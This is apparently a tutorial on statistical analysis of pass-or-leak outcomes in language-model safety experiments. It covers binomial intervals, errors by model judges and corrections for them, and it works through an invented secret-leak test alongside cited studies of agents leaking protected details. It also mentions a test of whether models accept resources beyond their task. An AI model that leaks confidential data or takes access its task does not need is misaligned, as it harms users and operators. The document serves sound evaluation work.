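# Analysing pass-or-leak outcomes in language-model safety experiments: Wilson intervals, mixed-effects logistic models and fixed sample sizes

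## Pass-or-leak data and what they can answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. In most products, it responds to the user's message and a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before that message. Safety researchers test these models by setting up a situation in which something could go wrong and recording whether it did, such as whether the assistant revealed a confidential fact. The resulting data are a column of 1s and 0s, one for each response.

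Statisticians have had methods for yes-or-no outcomes for about a century. Language-model experiments complicate these methods because several models receive the same prompts, and each model often answers the same prompt several times. Those repeated answers differ because the model generates words partly at random.

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 936 office tasks to 12 AI agents and ran every agent five times on each task. Each agent was a language model connected to software that let it use e-mail, calendars and documents. Another language model judged the results, and a task counted as a leak when at least one protected detail reached an outsider who should not have had it. On the first run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% to 94.4% across the agents.

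### One row per answer

The following invented experiment has the same structure and is small enough to follow by hand. In each of 100 scenarios, an assistant holds a confidential fact and a user writes something that might draw it out. Four models, A to D, each answer every scenario five times under each of two conditions, with and without a warning in the system prompt against revealing the fact. This makes 100 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 4,000 outcomes.

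Each scenario is an item, and each of the five answers to it is a repeat. All the outcomes of one model under one condition form a cell, so the invented experiment has eight cells of 500 outcomes. The most useful way to store them is one row per answer:

| Item | Model | Condition | Repeat | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | no warning | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A | no warning | 2 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
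| 17 | A | no warning | 1 | 1 |
| 17 | A | warning | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 100 | D | warning | 5 | 0 |

Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the same layout and distinguishes the unit of observation from the unit of analysis. The unit of observation is the single answer. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion, which may well be the item or the model. A dataset with 4,000 rows may therefore contain fewer than 4,000 separate pieces of evidence.

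The leak rate is the probability that an answer is a leak. Nobody sees it directly. What a researcher sees is the observed leak rate, the number of leaks divided by the number of scored answers. For model A, counting only the first answer to each item, 12 of 100 invented scenarios leak without the warning and 4 of 100 leak with it. Because the rows keep track of the item, the two results also line up scenario by scenario:

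| Model A, first answers (invented) | Leak with warning | No leak with warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak without warning | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| No leak without warning | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Ten scenarios leak only without the warning, two leak only with it, two leak both times and 86 never leak. A researcher who recorded only the totals, 12 leaks without the warning and 4 with it, could not recover these counts, because anywhere from 0 to 4 scenarios could have leaked both times.

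### Odds and log-odds

The simplest way to compare the two conditions is to subtract their leak rates, which gives a fall of 8 percentage points, from 12% to 4%. Many statistical models use log-odds instead. The odds of a leak are $p/(1-p)$, the chance of a leak divided by the chance of none, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Without the warning, the odds are 12/88, or about 0.136, and the log-odds are about −1.99. With the warning, the odds are 4/96, or about 0.042, and the log-odds are about −3.18. The warning is therefore associated with a drop of 1.19 in the log-odds, which is the same as dividing the odds by 3.3.

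Logistic models use log-odds because log-odds can take any value, whereas a rate must lie between 0 and 1. A model can therefore add up effects on the log-odds scale without predicting an impossible leak rate such as −3%. The regression in *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), an evaluation of language models across many languages, puts the chance of a correct answer on this scale so that effects can be added.

The drawback of the log-odds scale is that the same step can mean different changes in percentage points. A drop of 1.19 takes model A's leak rate from 12% to 4%, a fall of 8 points, but would take a model that leaks half the time down to 23%, a fall of 27 points. Also, a cell with no leaks has observed log-odds of minus infinity, which is a problem in safety data because zeros are common.

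### The binomial distribution and its three assumptions

How far might the 12 move if someone ran the experiment again? The usual starting point is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of seeing exactly $k$ leaks in $n$ answers when each answer leaks with probability $p$:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The first factor counts the ways of choosing which $k$ answers leak, and the rest is the probability of each way. The average count is $np$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If model A's true leak rate were 12%, then 100 answers would give 12 leaks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.2. About 96% of repetitions would give between 6 and 18 leaks, a wide range that a results table showing only "12%" leaves out.

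One of the formula's three assumptions is that the number of trials is fixed. This holds here if the researcher chose 100 scenarios beforehand and did not keep adding more until the result looked clear.

Every trial must also have the same probability of a leak. Model A may leak nearly every time when the user poses as the owner of the secret and almost never when a stranger simply asks. If the researcher drew the scenarios at random from a large pool, this difference is not a problem for the first answers, because before the draw each has the same chance of being a leak, which is the average over the pool. If the 100 scenarios are a fixed list, the probabilities differ, and the number of leaks varies less than the binomial formula predicts.

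The third assumption is that outcomes are independent, so knowing one does not help predict another. One answer per scenario may satisfy this, but five answers to the same scenario almost certainly do not, because they share whatever makes it easy or hard. The coding experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had five runs on each proposed code change, so its analysis treats the code change, not the run, as the unit of inference.

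The figures from Guo and colleagues give a sense of how badly the assumption can fail. Their most careful agent, Claude Opus 5 running in the Claude Code software, leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run. If every task had carried that same chance in every run, independently, the share that leaked at least once in five runs would have been $1-0.675^5$, or 86%. Guo and colleagues observed 46.0%. Put differently, four in five of the tasks that passed the first time passed all five times. (The two percentages also describe different things. The chance that one run leaks and the chance that at least one of five leaks are both reasonable to report, but a reader has to know which one is on the page.)

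### Confidence intervals, and what a repetition repeats

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the experiment, if the method's assumptions hold. The 95% describes the method, so any single interval may or may not contain the true leak rate, and nobody can tell which from the interval alone. A method's coverage is how often its intervals actually contain the true value. When an assumption fails, the coverage of intervals labelled 95% can drop far below 95%.

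The definition depends on what counts as a repetition of the experiment. One researcher might put the same 100 scenarios to model A again and collect fresh answers, while another might draw 100 new scenarios of the same kind. Both have repeated the experiment, but the observed leak rate will usually vary more in the second case because the scenarios change as well as the answers. Researchers therefore need to specify the target quantity before computing an interval. The target quantity is the rate or difference that the analysis is meant to estimate, including the items and models it covers.

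*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the two readings. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential test items similar to those questions. These definitions concern correct answers, but they apply equally to leaks. Let $p_i$ be model A's probability of leaking on scenario $i$. The benchmark leak rate is the average of $p_i$ over the 100 scenarios, and the generalized leak rate is the average over the whole population of scenarios that those 100 represent.

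The best simple estimate of both is the same 12%. The uncertainty is different. For the benchmark leak rate the only source of variation is the randomness of the model's answers to a given scenario. For the generalized leak rate there is a second source, the selection of the scenarios. With $N$ items and $R$ repeats of each, the variance of the observed rate is

$$\frac{\mu_w}{NR}\ \text{ for the benchmark rate,}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\mu_w}{NR}\ \text{ for the generalized rate.}$$

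Here $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the noise within an item, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ from item to item. More repeats shrink the within-item term but not the between-item term, which shrinks only with more items.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that model A always leaks on 12 of the 100 invented scenarios and never on the other 88. Rerunning those scenarios gives 12 leaks every time, so the benchmark leak rate is 12% with no uncertainty. Someone who draws 100 new scenarios might get 8 leaks or 15, which is the kind of variation the binomial formula predicts. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, works through the same limit with half the problems always solved and half never solved, and argues that benchmarks are close to it when a model nearly always or nearly never solves each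 problem.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times per problem under each of two prompts. For the typical model, treating the 495 runs under one prompt as independent trials gave an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those 99. A nominal 95% interval at half its proper width contains the true value only about two times in three. The direction of both errors is general, but the factor of two is specific to that benchmark, where a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, and to a setting that kept the randomness of the answers low.

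According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly on its own questions but be a poor guide to which model is better at that kind of question.

### Which items the claim is about

Ye gives cases where the fixed set is the right target, such as reporting results on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. When the problems stand in for a population of tasks, the generalized quantity is the one to estimate. Most safety claims seem to be of this second kind. A company that wants to know whether its assistant will keep customers' secrets cares about a researcher's 100 made-up scenarios only as a guide to the conversations its customers will have. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a teaching chapter on AI measurement, makes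 the same point about benchmarks in general, that people report the number because they expect it to generalize.

The interval for the generalized target assumes that the items resemble a random draw from the population in question, so the generalization is justified only if they do. Guo and colleagues built a stress test and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that 32.5% is a rate for tasks picked because they provoke leaks. The rate in an ordinary working week could be much lower, and the width of the interval does not account for that difference.

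*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a single item to test whether four AI models protect a distressed user as well by voice as by text. In the vignette, a user reports an injury after a fight. The study collected 30 answers from each model in each of three settings: a voice app, a text interface, and voice input sent straight to the provider's API. Among other things, it recorded whether each answer told the user to get medical care. All four models did so in 30 of 30 answers by text, but by voice Claude and Gemini did so in 25, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10.

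GPT's voice app gave medical advice in 21 of 30 answers, or 70%. Lee and colleagues report a 95% interval from 52% to 83%, using the Wilson method, which behaves well for proportions near 0 and 1. The interval estimates how often the app would give medical advice in response to this one vignette over many more tries. Ten different speakers recorded the vignette, so the interval includes a little variation between voices, but it includes none between situations. With 3,000 answers instead of 30, the interval would be only about three points wide, but it still would not show what GPT does when the caller has a burn or has taken too many pills. In the formula above, $N$ is 1, and $\sigma_b^2$ cannot be estimated from one item. Lee and colleagues note that their intervals describe variability within a cell and give no basis for inference across scenarios.

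The study still refutes the belief that these products respond alike by voice and by text, because one solid counterexample is enough and a drop from 30 of 30 to 10 of 30 is far too large to be luck. It does not provide an estimate of the average drop across the emergencies that people bring to these products.

### Which models the claim is about

The same question comes up for models: a researcher can ask about A, B, C and D by name, or about language models in general with these four as a sample. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the named models as fixed and the questions as random, which is probably the natural choice. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check on its main analysis that treats the experiment's six models as draws from a broader population, but the resulting estimate of how much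 models differ from one another is very imprecise. Lin advises researchers with fewer than five models, as in the invented experiment, to treat model-level results as descriptive and not to generalize beyond the models they tested. Providers also update their products without notice, so "model A" has to mean a particular version on particular dates.

All of this is easier to settle before the results are in. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define precisely what they measure in advance, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of how they tend to behave, but the advice suits leak experiments just as well. In the invented experiment, the researcher could define the measure as the leak rate without the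 warning minus the leak rate with it, for the tested version of model A, averaged over the population of scenarios from which the 100 came. Using the first answers, the estimated difference is 8 percentage points. If the definition instead averages over only these 100 scenarios, the estimate is still 8 points, but the interval around it has to change.

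## Deciding what counts as a leak, and correcting for labelling errors

Each 1 in the invented table means that an answer was judged to have revealed the secret. Suppose the secret is that two companies will announce a merger on 14 May. An assistant that writes "the merger is on 14 May" has leaked it, and one that changes the subject has not, but many answers are harder to classify. "Expect news in the middle of May" reveals the approximate date but not the merger. "The two firms will soon be one" reveals the merger without using the word, so a program that searches the answers for "merger" will miss it. "I'm not allowed to discuss the merger on 14 May" is phrased as a refusal but reveals both the merger and its date.

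A sensible rule judges an answer by what a reader who did not know the secret could state after reading it, regardless of tone. The rule must also set how much disclosure counts as a leak. Guo and colleagues set a low threshold of a single protected detail. Another approach is to grade the answers first and then choose a cut-off. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured how often models trained to reason at length before answering help with harmful requests. One of their scoring guides runs from 1, a refusal or an answer with no harmful content, to 5, complete fulfilment of the request. A grade of 2 means that the model essentially refuses but reveals a minor risky detail, and 3 means partial help. When they sorted prompts by these grades to build a training set, they counted 3 and above as unsafe. That cut-off would be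 too lenient for secrets, because the minor detail in an answer graded 2 may be the secret itself.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the stricter rule. One of his tests offers a model resources or access that its task does not require. Only a clear refusal counts as aligned, so a hedged reply counts against the model. Both rules are defensible, but readers can compare two leak rates only if they know how each study scored hedged replies.

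The rule must also specify which text counts. Open models often display their reasoning, and a secret can appear there even when it is absent from the final answer. Latif and colleagues therefore define three unsafe rates. "Ans" covers only final answers and excludes prompts that didn't receive one. "Any" covers all prompts and counts an output as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. "Full" also covers all outputs, but each output gets a single verdict as a whole. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised Ans by 1.7 percentage points and Any by 5.2.

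### Empty, truncated and failed outputs

Some trials produce no answer to label. The model may reach its length limit while still reasoning, return an empty message, or never receive the prompt because the connection failed. The researcher can exclude these cases from the denominator or count them as non-leaks, and this choice can affect the results more than anything else in the analysis.

Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the 1,200 prompts of AILuminate, a public set of hazardous requests. They obtained final answers to only 765 prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that VibeThinker's developers started from, answered all 1,200 prompts, and 186 of its answers were unsafe.

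| Treatment of missing answers | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 140/765 = 18.3% | 186/1,200 = 15.5% |
| Counted as safe | 140/1,200 = 11.7% | 186/1,200 = 15.5% |
| Counted as unsafe | 575/1,200 = 47.9% | 186/1,200 = 15.5% |

The first two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Latif and colleagues report the 18.3% and warn that the lower figure does not demonstrate safer behaviour, because a missing answer is not a refusal. The last row is an implausible worst case, but it shows the most that the 435 missing answers could raise the leak rate.

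Which row is right depends on the quantity being estimated. If the question is how often a user obtains the secret, an attempt that produced nothing leaked nothing and belongs in the denominator. This reasoning fails when the answer is missing because of the researcher's own length limit, since a product with a higher limit would have gone on to answer. The answered-only rate describes how the model behaves when it answers. It applies to the unanswered prompts only if they resemble the rest, and they may well not, since a prompt that sets off endless reasoning is probably unusual.

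The same study treated GPT-5.5 differently. The model returned empty messages on 115 of the 1,200 prompts, and the provider's filter blocked another 96. The audit scored all 211 as safe without judging any text, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%. The rate was 3.03% on the 989 outputs that the judge read. The gap is small here, but the lower figure reflects both the provider's filter and the model's behaviour.

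Labels can also be missing. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark scored by several language models, the safety filter on one judge, Fanar, disproportionately blocked it from judging violating answers. Leaving out the unlabelled rows then lowers the observed violation rate, because violations are overrepresented among them. Rows missing for reasons unrelated to their content, such as a file that fails to load, don't bias the rate in this way.

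It is therefore best to store the raw outcome (leak, no leak, refusal, empty, truncated, failed call, unlabelled) and derive the 0 or 1 from it by a rule written before seeing the results. Anyone can then recompute the rate under another rule.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

Even a clear rule has to be applied, and with 4,000 answers the judge is usually another language model. Different models give different verdicts. Latif and colleagues found that, on a shared set of responses, Claude Haiku marked about 23% as unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. Opus gave the same verdict 99% of the time when it judged the same text again, but that consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were accurate.

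Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true leaks that the judge labels as leaks. Specificity is the share of non-leaks that it labels as non-leaks, so one minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate. Write $\theta$ for the true leak rate, $p$ for the rate at which the judge reports leaks, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for the two accuracies. The judge's reports consist of leaks that it caught and false alarms:

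$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta) = (Se+Sp-1)\,\theta + (1-Sp)$$

Subtracting $1-Sp$ and dividing gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\theta = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same formula for model judges and estimates $Se$ and $Sp$ from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers with both a trusted label and the judge's label.

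Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 labelled 12 of model A's 100 invented first answers without the warning as leaks. The corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 8.2%. At that rate, 100 answers would contain 8.2 true leaks, of which the judge would catch 7.4, and 91.8 non-leaks, of which it would wrongly flag 4.6, giving the 12 labelled leaks.

With the warning, the judge reports 4 leaks in 100, and the formula gives (0.04 − 0.05)/0.85, or −1.2%. The result is negative because false alarms alone would produce 5 reports in 100 on average, and this sample happened to contain 4. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a language model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets negative corrected estimates to zero. That is reasonable for reporting a single rate, but an estimate of zero does not show that the model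 never leaks. If the true rate were 3%, this judge would still report 4 leaks or fewer about one time in eight. Setting the estimate to zero also distorts the comparison between conditions, reducing the corrected fall from 9.4 points to 8.2.

### Why low leak rates are the hardest case

When leaks are rare, nearly every answer is a non-leak that could trigger a false alarm. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that 63% of its strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of cases contained a real fault, but only 25% would be correct if 1% did. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3% at most, which is low, but false alarms can still outnumber correct warnings when real faults are rarer than that.

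High sensitivity does not help much when leaks are rare. If the true leak rate is 2%, missing a tenth of the leaks lowers the measured rate to 1.8%, while a 5% false-alarm rate adds 4.9 percentage points.

The correction also has to use estimates of the judge's accuracy, and their uncertainty passes into the result. If $n$ answers have only the judge's label, and the calibration set contains $m_1$ known leaks and $m_0$ known non-leaks, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

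$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right]$$

In a calibration set, the invented judge caught 45 of 50 known leaks and passed 95 of 100 known non-leaks. The standard error of the observed 12% is 3.2 points. Dividing by 0.85 raises it to 3.8, and uncertainty about the judge raises it again to 4.5. A rough 95% interval around the corrected 8.2% therefore extends about 9 points either way and includes zero. Almost all of the second increase comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because its variance is multiplied by $(1-\theta)^2$, which is close to 1 when leaks are rare. Even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of answers, this calibration set would leave the interval almost 5 points wide on each side.

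*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also gives a formula for dividing the calibration labels between known leaks and known non-leaks to shorten the interval. In the invented example, the formula gives about eight known non-leaks for every known leak.

Simulation can do the same job as the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated its judge's sensitivity as 61/70 and its specificity as 91/94. It then ran 10,000 simulations, each of which resampled the 82 scientific papers, recomputed the observed rate, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. If a judge raises no false alarms in 50 known non-leaks, both methods treat its specificity as exactly 100%, even though a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate would also raise none about one time in thirteen.

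### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Some experiments are run to make a decision, such as whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerated limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses a small set of human labels and a much larger set of judge labels. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the judge labels contain clearly fewer failures than expected under that assumption.

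Their procedure converts the limit $\alpha$ on the true leak rate into the corresponding judged rate, $\alpha' = (1-Sp)+(Se+Sp-1)\alpha$. It then subtracts a margin for chance in the judged sample and uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. For a limit of 25%, the invented judge would report 26.25%. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human labels, 20 of them leaks, the margin for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model is 4.1 percentage points. The judged rate must therefore be below 22.1%, which corresponds to a true leak rate of about 20%. If the judge's accuracy were known exactly, a true rate of about 24% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate the judge's accuracy the "Oracle Gap". A test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed rate below 18%, so using the judge helps in this case.

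The judged sample does not always beat the human labels alone. They derive a condition for when it does, which becomes hard to meet at low leak rates. For a model that truly leaks 5% of the time and a limit of 10%, the invented judge fails the condition, so the human labels alone do better. The judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 2% instead of 5% to be worth using.

Experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot answers broadly matched the theory. The 5% guarantee is approximate because the theorem includes an error term that shrinks as the human-labelled sets grow, and the paper warns about very small calibration sets and rare failures. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct. This is easier to meet in leak experiments, because the researcher planted the secret and knows what it is.

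*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two kinds of data but estimates the failure rate by constrained maximum likelihood. This method chooses, from the permitted values, the failure rate and judge error rates that make the full set of labels most probable.

### When the errors differ between models or conditions

If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both conditions, the false alarms largely cancel when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by $Se+Sp-1$, so it is smaller but has the same sign. Kaplan uses this kind of cancellation to argue that an imperfect judge can still detect a change in a model if the judge's biases stay the same.

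That proviso matters because a warning in the system prompt may change how answers read as well as whether they leak. Suppose that 5% of answers are leaks in both conditions, but the warning replaces chatty answers that come close to leaking with short refusals, and the judge's false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1%. The reported leak rate would fall from about 9% to about 5%, even though the warning prevented no leaks.

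Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But its labels give success rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more real successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, in practice, the accuracy of safety judges depends on the attack, the model under attack and the type of content.

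Correcting with a single calibration set can then make matters worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was available. One judge, Mistral Large, gave these results:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | – |
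| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was poor, with $Se+Sp-1$ at 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and dividing by such small values magnified the mismatch. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, avoids that division. It starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. If the judge is useless, the fraction falls to about zero and the estimate relies only on the human labels. Here PPI++ got the direction right but overshot, and its interval excludes the true value.

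These data measure accuracy, and the judge was unusually bad, so the size of the failure may differ for leaks. But in mathematics, where the judge was better and its error rates did not clearly differ between the models, the shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points when the true difference was +0.3. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when they are low or differ between models.

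That is hard to follow when leaks are rare, since 50 human-labelled answers from a cell with a 4% leak rate would contain about two leaks. People can do less labelling in that situation by reading every answer that the judge flags, which removes the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to look for misses. If the judge flagged 12% of the 4,000 invented answers, people would read those 480 plus the sample. The sample still has to be large, because finding no leak in 100 unflagged answers is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 3% among all the unflagged answers.

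## The Wilson interval for a single rate

Suppose that, after people have checked the labels in the invented experiment, there are still 12 leaks among model A's 100 first answers without the warning and 4 among the 100 with it. Each rate needs an interval. The standard interval formulas for a single rate assume independent outcomes, so they suit these first answers but not the full set of 500 outcomes in a cell.

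### The textbook interval

Most introductory courses teach the same formula. If $k$ of $n$ answers are leaks, the observed leak rate is $\hat p=k/n$ and the 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, which estimates how much the observed rate would vary if the experiment were repeated. The 1.96 is there because the binomial distribution resembles a normal distribution, or bell curve, when $n$ is large, and about 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For model A without the warning, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points and the interval, called the Wald interval, runs from 5.6% to 18.4%.

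The textbook interval breaks down when there are no leaks. Then $\hat p$ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 clean answers don't prove that the model never leaks. The same problem occurs when the observed rate is 100%. All four assistants that Lee and colleagues tested by text gave medical advice in 30 of 30 answers, so the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%.

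Slightly higher counts give impossible limits. With 1, 2 or 3 leaks in 100, the lower limit is negative, and for 3 leaks the interval is −0.3% to 6.3%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, found both problems on a public benchmark of 20 tasks in which models had to spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation.)

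A researcher can replace a negative lower limit with zero, but poor coverage is harder to fix. If model A truly leaked 2% of the time, about 13% of experiments with 100 answers would contain no leaks. Each of those would give an interval of 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so coverage could be at most 87%.

Collecting a few hundred more answers does not reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage directly and found that it jumps up and down as $n$ grows. For a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from experiments with exactly one leak, which make up about 15% of experiments at this true rate. With 591 trials, their interval reaches 0.5006% and just includes the true rate, but with 592 it stops at 0.4997% and misses it.

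The jumps are smaller further from zero, but they don't disappear. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%, because the interval for 6 leaks ends between those two rates. Many textbooks allow the formula when the expected numbers of leaks and non-leaks are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that coverage is still about 87% or less at some rates that satisfy this rule, however large the sample.

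### Deriving Wilson's interval

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. If the true rate were $p$, the observed rate would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The Wilson interval contains every $p$ for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 such standard deviations of $p$. These are the rates that a score test would not reject.

The textbook interval does nearly the same thing, except that it uses the standard error at the observed rate for every candidate rate. If model A's true leak rate were 19%, the standard deviation would be 3.9 points. The observed 12% would then be 1.8 standard deviations too low, so the Wilson interval includes 19%. The textbook formula uses 3.2 points instead, which makes the same gap 2.2 standard errors, so it excludes 19%. At 6%, the standard deviation is only 2.4 points and the observed 12% is 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the Wilson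 interval excludes 6%, but the textbook interval includes it. The Wilson interval sits higher than the textbook one because it accounts for the standard deviation being larger at 19% than at 6%.

The limits of the interval are the candidates exactly on the border between staying and going. Writing $z$ for 1.96, they satisfy

$$(\hat p-p)^2=\frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

Multiplying both sides by $n$, expanding the square and collecting the powers of $p$ gives a quadratic equation:

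$$(n+z^2)\,p^2-(2n\hat p+z^2)\,p+n\hat p^2=0$$

The quadratic formula then gives two solutions, the lower and upper limits:

$$p=\frac{2n\hat p+z^2\pm\sqrt{(2n\hat p+z^2)^2-4(n+z^2)\,n\hat p^2}}{2(n+z^2)}$$

Under the root, the terms in $n^2\hat p^2$ cancel and leave $z^2\left(4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2\right)$. Taking $z$ outside the root and dividing the top and bottom by 2 gives the usual form:

$$\frac{n\hat p+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

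With $z^2$ = 3.84, the interval for model A without the warning (12 leaks in 100) is centred at (12 + 1.92)/(100 + 3.84), or 13.4%. The half-width is 1.96/103.84 times the square root of 10.56 + 0.96, which is 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. With the warning (4 leaks in 100), the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, compared with 0.2% to 7.8% from the textbook formula.

The centre of the interval is the leak rate after adding 1.92 imaginary leaks and 1.92 non-leaks to the data, which pulls it towards 50%. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, write it as a weighted average of the observed rate and one half. With 100 answers, the half has a weight of 3.7%, and the weight shrinks as the sample grows. A results table should still give model A's observed leak rate as 12%, because 13.4% is only the midpoint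 of an interval that extends further above 12% than below it.

Agresti and Coull also suggest a shortcut for teaching, which adds two leaks and two non-leaks to the data and then applies the textbook formula. For 12 leaks in 100, this gives 6.9% to 20.0%. Brown and colleagues recommend the shortcut for samples above 40 because it is simple and close to Wilson's interval at those sizes. It is less close for rates near zero, which are often found in safety data. With no leaks in 100, its upper limit is 4.6%, almost a percentage point above Wilson's, and its lower limit is negative again.

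### Exact and Bayesian intervals

Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which $k$ or fewer leaks would have a 2.5% probability. Its lower limit is the rate at which $k$ or more leaks would have that probability, or zero if there were no leaks. Statisticians call the interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate.

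A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each leak rate is before we see the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $k$ leaks in $n$ answers, updating this prior gives the posterior, which is a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1) with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate lies inside this interval with 95% probability. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

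The four methods give these intervals for the invented data and for a cell with no leaks:

| Method | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 0.2% to 7.8% | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 7.0% to 19.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 9.9% | 6.4% to 20.0% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.6% to 9.8% | 7.0% to 19.8% |

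Wilson's interval and the beta interval agree to a tenth of a point for 4 and 12 leaks. With no leaks, the beta interval still cuts 2.5% of the posterior from each end, so it excludes a true rate of zero even though the data are consistent with zero.

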